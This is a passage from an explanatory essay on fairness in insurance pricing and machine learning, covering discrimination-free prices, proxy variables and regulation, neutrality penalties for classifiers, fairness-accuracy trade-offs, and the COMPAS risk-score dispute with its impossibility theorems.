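Lindholm and colleagues give a health insurance example with invented numbers, in which women claim more often than men and make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers. An unaware model predicts 0.229 claims per smoker and 0.176 per non-smoker. The discrimination-free figures are 0.200 and 0.184. Smokers still pay more, but the difference is about 70% smaller, because most of it came from the unaware model using smoking as a proxy for being female. If smokers were mostly men, the unaware model would understate the risk of smoking, and the discrimination-free price for smokers would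 be higher than the unaware one.

In the same example, discrimination-free prices cover only 110.77 of the 112 in claims. The insurer can fix this by raising the weight on women from 44.8%, their share of customers, to 48.3%.

### How much proxies matter in practice

Aseervatham and colleagues measured how much prices differ between deletion and averaging, using about 38,000 compulsory liability policies that a German car insurer held in 2011, before the ban. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 more than comparable women, and women aged 71 to 75 paid about €37 more than comparable men. The researchers estimated prices with sex included, with sex deleted, and with sex included and then averaged out, as in the discrimination-free price.

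Deleting sex barely affected the model. The simplest version explained 74.2% of the variation in premiums, down from 74.8%. Deletion and averaging gave almost the same prices for middle-aged drivers but different prices for young and old drivers, with the largest difference for young women.

The researchers suggest that fit fell only slightly because other variables acted as proxies for sex. But sex already made little difference to middle-aged drivers' premiums, so removing it could not have reduced fit much for them, and the overall figure doesn't show the ages at which proxies matter. The study also estimates insurers' probable response to the ban rather than measuring their actual response.

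Proxies can matter for ethnicity too. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* describes a study in which the four researchers who proposed the discrimination-free price examined a motor insurance portfolio. Under standard pricing models, young members of one minority ethnic group would pay more than they would if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on the price.

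Better data can remove the problem. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the unaware and discrimination-free prices are the same if costs no longer depend on D once X is known. If Group A costs more only because its members brake late, an insurer that records braking doesn't need to know a customer's group to predict costs. Many British insurers now offer telematics devices, which record how a customer drives and so require the customer to accept being tracked. HM Treasury reports that these devices have let safer drivers pay less.

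### The data that blindness forbids

To calculate a discrimination-free price, the insurer must know which past customers were men and which were women, because the calculation averages over men's and women's costs. Blindness would require deleting that information. The insurer doesn't need to know a new customer's sex to quote a price, because the finished formula uses only X.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow insurers to collect and store customers' sex and to use it for internal risk assessment, reinsurance and advertising, as long as individual prices don't differ because of it. For religion or sexual orientation, Lindholm and colleagues point out that insurers rarely have the data, that customers may find the questions intrusive and lie, and that collecting the answers could itself be open to legal challenge.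 *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* adapts the method to attributes disguised to protect privacy. For example, a customer's recorded answer might be changed at random with a known probability, so that the insurer could estimate group averages without being sure about any individual.

An insurer can't average prices across the sexes when a permitted fact applies to only one sex. If it prices by type of college, for example, it can't estimate what a man from a girls' college would cost, because no men attended one. Lindholm and colleagues' simple solution is to leave that fact out of the pricing.

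### Customers who leave

A ban can also change who buys insurance. At a common price of 150, Group B's members pay 50 more than they cost to insure, and some may go without. If half of them leave, the average cost of the remaining customers rises to about 167. The insurer has to raise its price, which gives the rest of Group B more reason to leave. Economists call this adverse selection. The ban then reduces efficiency as well as shifting money between groups, because some people go without cover they would have bought at a price matching their own risk.

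The common reply is that customers can't leave the market if the law requires them to buy cover, as it does for car liability insurance in Germany. This reply is much weaker for life insurance, the product at issue in Test-Achats, because it is voluntary. Aseervatham and colleagues also cite several scholars who think the danger of adverse selection is exaggerated even when insurance is voluntary.

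Customers who must buy insurance can still switch insurers. Suppose one company charges everyone 150 and a rival charges the unaware prices of 180 for large cars and 120 for smaller ones. Drivers of smaller cars will move to the rival, leaving the first company with large-car drivers who cost 180 on average. So a single insurer would struggle to adopt discrimination-free prices unless its competitors had to do the same. Health insurance has similar problems. *How can the regulator show evidence of (no) risk selection* explains that a mandate stops low-risk people from refusing cover, but many other forms of selection remain. For example, an insurer can offer poor services to the people it expects to lose money on. Regulators can reduce the incentive to do this with payments that compensate insurers for high-risk customers.

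*Demand heterogeneity in insurance markets* (Geruso, 2017) finds that, in data from a health plan, men and women with the same medical risk differed strikingly in how much they would pay for cover, as did younger and older people. Charging everyone the same price for a given contract therefore creates a further inefficiency, because it can't sort all of them efficiently between contracts, even if everyone buys cover.

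### How regulators treat proxies

The European Commission's guidelines permit factors correlated with sex if they are true risk factors "in their own right". Car insurers may price by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not by a driver's height or weight. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) likens the EU rule to blindness, with only partial limits on proxies for sex.

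The Commission's test is hard to apply when a factor both affects risk and indicates the driver's sex. A powerful engine may cause accidents and also suggest that the driver is a man, and the guidelines give no method for separating the two effects. Averaging separates them, so an insurer could keep engine size in its model and charge only for the engine's own effect on risk.

Some American rules restrict the proxies. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) reports that regulators in Washington State have moved to restrict or ban credit-based insurance scores, which may act as proxies for race and income. Insurers then also lose whatever information about risk the scores contain.

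Colorado has turned to testing instead. A 2021 law targets unfair discrimination in insurance, and a draft regulation of September 2023 would require life insurers to test every year whether their use of outside consumer data leads to unfair differences by race or ethnicity. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that such tests look at how the estimated effect of a variable changes when race is added to the model. In the car example, large cars appear to add 60 to costs when the model omits the group but nothing when the model includes it, so the whole effect is proxy discrimination. A simpler test, which checks whether the permitted variables can predict race, can show that proxy discrimination is possible but not how much it affects prices.

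New York's regulator requires insurers to show that the characteristics they use are not proxies that may produce unlawful discrimination. Actuaries have not agreed on one remedy. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a price designed to be insensitive to the protected attribute. In its example, the price usually lies between the best estimates for men and women, but for the riskiest drivers it exceeds both.

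Insurers that have not recorded race must infer it before they can run Colorado's test, typically from details such as names and addresses. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), these guesses can distort the results. An insurer that avoids recording race may therefore be unable to tell reliably whether its prices depend on it.

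## A classifier trained to be neutral

An insurer can fit its pricing model first and average out the influence of sex afterwards. Developers can also build neutrality into training by adding a penalty to the objective that grows as predictions depend more on something the model should ignore. They choose the weight on this penalty according to how much accuracy they are willing to give up. But the penalty requires a measure of dependence, and if developers choose a bad one, a classifier can count as perfectly neutral while it favours one group.

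### Adding neutrality to the objective

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, such as "hire" and "reject". In 2012, *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, by Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, introduced an early method for training classifiers to be neutral. It penalizes mutual information between the decision and the sensitive attribute, which measures how much knowing a person's group reduces the uncertainty about the decision. The penalty is zero only under statistical parity, when the groups' approval rates are equal. The method is still in use, and Holistic AI's *Prejudice Remover Regularizer* describes a version in a software library.

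Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) also applied the idea to recommendations in *Information Neutral Recommender System*. They wanted to reduce the "filter bubble", in which personalisation narrows what people see. A user names a viewpoint, and the system tries to make recommendations that don't depend on it. Mutual information was slow to compute, so the first version could handle only very small datasets. The team later switched to a simpler penalty that reduces the gap between the average predicted scores on the two sides of the viewpoint.

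Fukuchi and Sakuma (2015) put both uses into one framework in *Neutralized Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalization Neutrality Bound*. The framework has two rules, both applied to the same information x about a person. The target hypothesis f predicts what the developer wants to know, such as whether an applicant will do the job well. The viewpoint hypothesis g predicts what should not matter, such as the applicant's sex or a reader's opinion of nuclear power. Each rule produces a number, and only its sign counts, so f(x) > 0 might mean "hire" and g(x) > 0 might mean "man". The developer trains g beforehand on a moderate number of labelled examples. A company that doesn't record applicants' sex can therefore still use the method, but f will then be neutral towards g's guesses, including the wrong ones.

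Fukuchi and Sakuma define the neutrality risk of f as:

C(f, g) = |E[sgn(f(x)g(x))]|

Here sgn is +1 if f and g have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. The neutrality risk is therefore the difference, ignoring its sign, between how often the two rules agree and how often they disagree. It is 0 if they agree half the time, and 1 if they always agree or always disagree. Training then looks for the f that minimises:

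R(f) + Ω(f) + η C(f, g)

R(f) is the average loss on the training examples, and Ω(f) penalises complicated rules, which tend to memorise those examples. The weight η sets how much neutrality counts. If we leave Ω aside, training for neutrality can raise the average loss by at most η times the reduction in neutrality risk, because otherwise the original rule would have had the lower total. With η = 0.5, for example, cutting the neutrality risk from 0.4 to 0.1 can raise the average loss by at most 0.15.

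### Testing the definition on 100 people

Suppose g is positive for 70 of 100 people and negative for the other 30. A classifier that accepts everyone ignores g, but its output matches g for 70 people and differs for 30, so its neutrality risk is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Another classifier accepts 20 of the 70 and none of the 30. Its output matches g for those 20 and for the 30 in the smaller group, and differs for the other 50. Its neutrality risk is therefore 0, even though it rejects everyone in the smaller group.

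| Classifier | Accepted of the 70 | Accepted of the 30 | Neutrality risk | Gap in acceptance rates | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | 70 | 30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts a tenth of each group | 7 | 3 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts half of each group | 35 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts only from the larger group | 20 | 0 | 0 | 29 points | 0.12 bits |

Statistical parity and mutual information are both correct in all four cases. The neutrality risk can be wrong because two rules can agree often by chance. If g is positive for a share p of people, and f is independent of g and accepts a share r, the neutrality risk is |(2p − 1)(2r − 1)|. This is zero only if the groups are the same size or f accepts exactly half of people. When the groups are the same size, the neutrality risk equals the gap in acceptance rates, so it works well. In other cases, a developer could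 subtract (2p − 1)(2r − 1) from the average of sgn(f(x)g(x)) before taking the absolute value. The result is zero exactly when the two acceptance rates are equal.

The problem also appears in real data. Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, is commonly used to test predictions of who earns at least $50,000 a year. In the version used in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019), 67.3% of the people are men, and 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women have high incomes. A perfect predictor's output would agree with sex, meaning a high income for a man or a low income for a woman, for 49.9% of people, so its neutrality risk would be about 0.003. By this measure it would be almost perfectly neutral, even though it would predict a high income nearly three times as often for men as for women.

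### The convex relaxation and its guarantee

The neutrality risk is hard to minimise directly because it stays constant until somebody's decision flips, and then it jumps. Fukuchi and Sakuma replace it with a smoother substitute. The neutrality risk is small if neither the share of agreements nor the share of disagreements is much above one half, so they penalise the larger of the two and replace each count with a convex function, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards. If the loss is also convex, the whole objective is convex, unlike that of the prejudice remover, and an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

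For their main example they use the hinge function, which makes the penalty:

max( average of max(0, 1 − g(x)f(x)), average of max(0, 1 + g(x)f(x)) )

They then prove a bound for people outside the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the penalty over the whole population is at most:

penalty on the training data + 2L·𝓡 + c√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples, c is the largest value the convex function can take, and L is how steeply the function can change. 𝓡 measures how easily the available rules, multiplied by g, can fit random noise. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.014c, and it halves when the number of examples quadruples. In an experiment on artificial data, the gap between training and test neutrality also shrank as the sample grew.

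This bound shows that a classifier's penalty on the training data is a good estimate of its penalty on new data, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier is neutral. For any value of g(x)f(x), the two hinge terms add up to at least 2, so the larger average is never below 1. The penalty is also an upper limit on the shares of agreements and disagreements, but no share can exceed 1 anyway. A second theorem bounds the trained classifier's penalty by 1 + 1/η plus the same error terms. With the hinge function, it has the same weakness however large η is.

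The penalty can even reach its minimum while the neutrality risk is high. Suppose g(x)f(x) is 0.9 for one person and −0.3 for each of three others. Both averages are then 1, the lowest possible penalty. But f agrees with g about one person and disagrees about three, so the neutrality risk is 0.5. Menon and Williamson (2017) warn more generally in *The cost of fairness in classification* that a high score on a substitute measure of fairness need not mean that the classifier's decisions are fair. A developer should therefore also measure the decisions themselves on new people.

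### The neutral support vector machine

A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two categories with the boundary that has the widest margin on either side. In its simplest form, f(x) is a weighted sum of the facts about a person plus a constant. Fukuchi and Sakuma's neutral version adds the penalty above to the usual objective.

They compared it with the prejudice remover, a neutral form of logistic regression, and a modified naive Bayes classifier, all earlier methods. On the Adult dataset and Dutch census data, the methods predicted income and had to be neutral towards sex. For 45,211 bank customers, they predicted who would open a term deposit and had to be neutral towards whether the customer had a loan. For 1,000 German borrowers, they predicted credit risk and had to be neutral towards whether the borrower was a foreign worker. The researchers varied η from 0 to 100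 for their own method and measured accuracy as the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

The neutral support vector machine was the most accurate method on almost all the datasets. On the bank and German data, it combined accuracy and neutrality better than the prejudice remover and the neutral logistic regression did. Those two matched its neutrality on the census datasets but were less accurate. Naive Bayes was the most neutral method on the Dutch data, though generally the least accurate.

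These results don't show that the new penalty is better than the old ones. Fukuchi and Sakuma suggest that the gain in accuracy came from support vector machines being better classifiers even without the penalty. They also measured neutrality by the neutrality risk, and the Adult figures show that this can be close to zero for a classifier that strongly favours men.

### How much error statistical parity requires

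Statistical parity is a better measure of dependence, but enforcing it can reduce accuracy. Zhao and Gordon prove that under exact parity, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted event is recorded as happening.

The proof is short. Suppose a lender approves a share r of each group, while a share b₁ of the first group and b₂ of the second would repay. If r and b₁ differ, at least |r − b₁| of the first group must get the wrong decision, however well the lender chooses whom to approve. The same holds for the second group, so:

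error₁ + error₂ ≥ |r − b₁| + |r − b₂| ≥ |b₁ − b₂|

With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.3. If the groups are the same size, the overall error is at least 15%. Suppose there are 100 people in each group and the lender knows exactly who would repay. It could approve 45 from each group, which means refusing 15 good borrowers in the first and approving 15 bad ones in the second. Or it could approve 60 from each, which means approving 30 bad borrowers in the second. Either way, 30 of the 200 decisions are wrong, whereas none would be without the constraint.

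The overall error rate can be lower if one group is small. If the second group were a tenth of applicants, the lender could approve 60% of each group with an overall error rate of 3%, but all the mistakes would fall on the second group. When parity is only approximate, the sum of the two groups' error rates must be at least the difference in base rates minus the remaining gap in approval rates.

Zhao and Gordon then trained a neural network on the Adult dataset. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal representation, and penalized the first network when the adversary succeeded. They repeated the training with different weights on this penalty.

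| Weight on the penalty | Overall error | Men's and women's error rates added together | Gap in predicted high incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

Removing most of the gap added only 0.9 percentage points of error. The theorem allows this because it sets a minimum only for the total error. The base rates differ by 19.7 points, and the two error rates already added up to 27.5% before the researchers asked for any neutrality.

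### The case that the trade-off is real

Menon and Williamson explain that the accuracy a classifier loses by being neutral depends on how closely each person's estimated chance of a good outcome is aligned with their estimated chance of belonging to a particular group. Both are estimated from the same facts about the person. If the people who look likely to repay a loan are also the people who look likely to be men, making the classifier neutral towards sex greatly reduces its accuracy. The loss is small if the facts are little help in predicting sex. On their measure of neutrality based on the gap in acceptance rates, each further step towards neutrality reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

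Poe and El Mestari (2023) go further in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, arguing that the trade-off is an external constraint that exists wherever groups differ. They argue that researchers who blame it on how people frame the problem have confused cause and effect, because treating accuracy and similar outcomes across groups as competing goals can't make the groups different. Some researchers propose collecting more data to help the worse-off group. Poe and El Mestari reply that the sample then no longer represents the population, so good test results may not carry over to real use. They also think machine learning is least useful where the demand for equal outcomes is greatest, since a quota could produce the same result without any learning.

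I find their argument convincing for a highly accurate predictor under exact statistical parity, but they overstate it when they say that a predictor can be accurate and produce similar outcomes across groups only if the groups are already alike.

Suppose a bank knows only each applicant's group and that 60% of one group and 70% of the other repay their loans. If approving someone who defaults and rejecting someone who would repay count as equally bad mistakes, the most accurate rule is to approve everyone. This rule satisfies statistical parity without losing accuracy, even though the groups repay at different rates.

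Their experiment is also weak evidence about accuracy. They made three artificial datasets, altered them with standard methods for removing disparities, and measured how much the "group skew" changed. They did not report how accurately any classifier predicted outcomes before and after the alterations. The dataset with the highest group skew was one in which both groups had the same 50% chance of a good outcome, so the measure evidently reflects differences other than those that make parity reduce accuracy.

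### Four projects with almost no cost

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) looked for the trade-off in four settings where an organisation can help only a limited number of cases.

| Setting | What the model predicts | Places on the list | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
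| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Serious safety violations | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School support in El Salvador | Dropping out | 10,000 | Students who are over-age for their grade and others |
| Classroom crowdfunding in the US | Failure to reach the funding goal | 1,000 | Schools with more and less poverty |

They measured accuracy by precision, the share of cases on the list that had the predicted problem. Their neutrality constraint was equal recall, meaning the list should include the same share of each group's cases that had the problem. Before any adjustment, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for others in the jail project, and the disparity in the school project reached 250%.

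To correct this, the researchers gave each group its own score threshold and kept the total length of the list fixed. They chose the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to. Disparities fell substantially, while precision changed by at most one percentage point in any setting, or five people on a list of 500. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, although five to ten test periods per setting are too few to rule out a small loss on that basis alone.

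Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the short lists helped. Near a high threshold, many of the people just either side of it have the problem, so the adjustment mostly swaps one correct choice for another. They expect the adjustment to reduce precision more where lists are longer, or where the data predict outcomes much less well for one group. In the jail project, however, it did not change precision at any list length they tried.

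### Equally accurate models that treat groups differently

Neutrality can also require little loss of accuracy, because many different models are about equally accurate, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose two groups have 50 applicants each, and 25 in each group are qualified. One model accepts all 25 qualified applicants in the first group but only 15 in the second. Another accepts 20 qualified applicants in each. Both models make ten mistakes, so both are 90% accurate. The first has a 20-point gap in acceptance rates between the groups, while the second has none. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the second.

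Training many models and picking the most neutral may not be enough. In an initial test on the jail data, every unadjusted model that Rodolfa and colleagues tried had a significant racial disparity. Adjusting the thresholds changed precision by an average of only 0.06 percentage points, so equally accurate and more neutral models existed, but the researchers had to construct them.

### Why these findings are compatible

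Menon and Williamson's formula for the accuracy lost to neutrality helps explain why a real trade-off can be so small. The loss depends on which people get a different decision and how far their chances are from the threshold. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and a lender refuses ten applicants it would otherwise have approved. If each has a 55% chance of repaying, the lender expects 5.5 mistakes instead of 4.5, so neutrality adds one expected mistake. If each has a 95% chance, it adds nine.

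A perfect predictor has no borderline cases, so every decision it changes becomes a mistake, which is why parity lowers the all-knowing lender's accuracy by 15%. Real classifiers are unsure about many people, and can often become more neutral by changing decisions about them, with little loss of accuracy. Borderline cases also explain model multiplicity, since models can disagree about them without differing much in accuracy. As predictions improve, there are fewer borderline cases, and statistical parity can reduce accuracy more.

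The studies also use different constraints. A perfect predictor violates statistical parity whenever base rates differ, but it could fill a short list entirely with people who need help and still give every group equal recall. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) finds a similar contrast. With the overall shares of groups and outcomes held fixed, a stronger correlation between group and outcome worsens the trade-off under statistical parity. That correlation does not set the limit under equal error rates, a standard that became central to the dispute over risk scores for defendants. Rodolfa and colleagues' results therefore refute the assumption that neutrality always greatly reduces accuracy, but they don't show that statistical parity would have had little effect on accuracy in the same four settings.

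All these losses of accuracy are also calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. If the records are biased, a measured loss may not be a real one.

### Who chooses the point on the curve

In *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, Champion (2025) treats accuracy and fairness as separate objectives. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution improves one objective without making another worse. Pareto optimal solutions form a curve. Mathematics can rule out any solution that is worse than a point on the curve, but it can't determine which point to choose.

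A decision maker can choose the trade-off before training, by fixing a weight such as η, or afterwards, by comparing a range of solutions. Champion classes the prejudice remover among the methods that fix the weight first, and Fukuchi and Sakuma's objective has the same form. Fixing the weight first is efficient if the decision maker knows exactly what trade-off they want. But it is hard to tell in advance what trade-off a weight of 5 or 50 will produce, and evenly spaced weights may not give evenly spaced results. On Adult, raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points.

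Seeing the curve first would reveal this. Champion calls such a bend a "knee", where a small gain on one objective starts to require a large loss on another, and notes that it is a natural place to look when the decision maker has no clear preference. A knee doesn't settle how much a wrong decision matters compared with an unequal one, and Champion leaves the priority of each goal to further ethical work.

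Newer tools make it easier to compare more than two objectives. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025) built a framework that compares the trade-offs of different systems on several fairness measures at once, and tested it on three medical imaging datasets. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, extends the prejudice remover's approach to more than two categories and to combinations of attributes. Combinations matter because a classifier can satisfy statistical parity for sex and for race separately while rejecting all Black women and white men. This happens if the four combinations of sex and race are equally common and the classifier accepts equal numbers of white women and Black men.

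Someone therefore has to choose the groups and the measure before anyone can choose a point on the curve. In Rodolfa and colleagues' three projects with government agencies, the agencies' resources determined the length of the list, and the priorities of policymakers and other stakeholders shaped which outcome to predict and which groups to compare.

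## Risk scores for criminal defendants

Many American judges consult a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. One of the most widely used tools is COMPAS, a commercial program that rates defendants from 1 to 10. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes it as using more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history, but not race. In 2016 journalists accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants, and its developer denied the accusation using the same records. The two sides had tested different kinds of neutrality, and researchers soon proved that a score can almost never satisfy both.

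### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the data behind the accusation. The news organisation obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly for decisions about release before trial. Its reporters matched defendants to court records by name and date of birth, then checked who had a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets. COMPAS classes scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, and the reporters counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

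| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. For Black defendants, it was 805 out of 1,795, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low risk. It was much higher for white defendants than for Black defendants.

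In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the tool's developer, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) explains that the company relied on the comparison in the last row of the table. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, similar shares of each group reoffended, which she calls predictive parity. Other critics showed that COMPAS was also calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended about equally often in both groups. For example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

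The journalists grouped people by whether they reoffended and compared their scores, while the company grouped them by score and compared how often they reoffended. Equal false positive rates matter to a defendant who won't reoffend and wants the same chance as anyone else of avoiding a wrong label. Calibration matters to a judge, who sees the score but doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend.

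ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases in its data and found errors in matching people to records in 3.75% of them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important mistake in the files on reoffending within two years, which many later studies use. If those files held too many reoffenders, they would overstate the base rates and the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffend. The false positive and false negative rates would be less affected, because the first is calculated only among defendants who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did.

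Some critics also thought the cutoff for "higher risk" was too low. But when ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

### Why the two tests conflict

Chouldechova showed that this imbalance wasn't a peculiarity of COMPAS. Her argument uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
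- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend. The tool correctly rates a share 1 − FNR of them higher risk, which gives pN(1 − FNR) true positives. For every PPV true positives there are 1 − PPV false positives, so the number of false positives is pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

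FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups. With a base rate of 0.5, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40%. With a base rate of 0.3, it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 17%.

Counting people gives the same result. Of 1,000 people in the first group, 500 reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them and 200 of the 500 who do not. Of 1,000 people in the second group, 300 reoffend, and the tool flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 who do not. In each group, 60% of the people flagged reoffend, but a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

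In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Across all defendants, COMPAS had a positive predictive value of about 61% and a false negative rate of about 37%. If both figures had been the same for each group, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would therefore produce about 16 points of the 21-point gap between the groups' actual false positive rates.

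If two groups have different base rates, equalising their error rates makes the same rating more reliable for one group than for the other. With a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, a higher-risk rating would be right 67% of the time in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 46% of the time in a group with a base rate of 0.3. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same rating differently depending on the defendant's race.

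### The impossibility theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability, without any cutoff. They considered three conditions:

1. Calibration within groups: in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
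2. Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or the two groups have equal base rates. If the base rates are equal, a tool can meet the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but identical scores don't help a judge tell defendants apart.

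A few lines of algebra show why there are only two exceptions. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. Then p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If the groups have the same x and y but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, if y = 0.6, the average score of people who do not reoffend would be 0.40 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.17 in a group with a base rate of 0.3.

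A second theorem shows that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues note that both results apply to human judgements of risk as well as to algorithms.

### The cost in public safety

If a court can't have every kind of neutrality, it needs to know how much each one costs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat this as a constrained problem like the ones in earlier sections. The objective is the benefit of preventing violent crimes minus the cost of detaining people:

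E[Y·d(X)] − c·E[d(X)]

The constant c is the average number of violent crimes that a detention must prevent to be worthwhile. Without any constraint, the best rule is to detain every defendant whose probability of committing a violent crime if released is at least c, whatever their race. With a constraint on racial disparities, the best rule generally uses a different threshold for each race.

To estimate how each constraint would affect violent crime, the researchers used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from the Broward County data. They counted defendants as reoffenders if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. Instead of COMPAS scores, they used their own statistical model, which left out race and ranked defendants slightly more accurately. They assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants, the share whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk. For each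 constraint, they looked for the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Constraint | What must be equal across races | Detainees who are low-risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Detention rate | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 14% | 7% |
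| Conditional statistical parity | Detention rate among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low-risk" here means the court would release the person if it considered only public safety. Under statistical parity, a court that detained 300 of 1,000 defendants would hold 51 low-risk people and release 51 higher-risk people in their place. The increases in crime are measured against violent reoffending by the people a court would release without the constraint, so 9% does not mean nine more violent crimes per 100 defendants.

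These trade-offs look larger than the negligible ones that Rodolfa and colleagues found, but most of their projects had short lists, while this court detains almost a third of defendants. The constraints also differ, as does how the trade-offs are measured.

The estimates assume that all violent crimes are equally bad and all detentions equally harmful, although detaining a single parent probably does more harm than detaining someone without children. They also assume that judges follow the thresholds exactly, and they leave out long-term effects on families and neighbourhoods.

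Ignoring neutrality also has a drawback. With one threshold for everyone, the court would detain 40% of Black and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants.

Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk rating always adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in punishment between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures and a 12-month penalty, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who do not reoffend. If a higher-risk rating brings help, such as drug treatment, instead of punishment, the gap would benefit Black defendants.

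Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that, under race-specific thresholds, a court could release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. In American courts, this would probably trigger "strict scrutiny", the most demanding test of whether the government may treat people differently by race. A court can also reduce the harm without separate thresholds by raising the threshold for everyone, gathering better data, or supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

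### Arrests, thresholds and the spread of risk

All these figures use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Suppose half the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, but the police catch 90% of offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 45% and 30%. A tool calibrated to arrests would give the first group higher scores even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

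This objection is strongest for minor crimes, where the police have more discretion. For violent crimes, Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite evidence that the racial mix of people arrested matches victims' reports and what people say about their own offending. The objection therefore applies less to the estimates based on violent crime than to the dispute over COMPAS, which concerned arrests for almost any crime.

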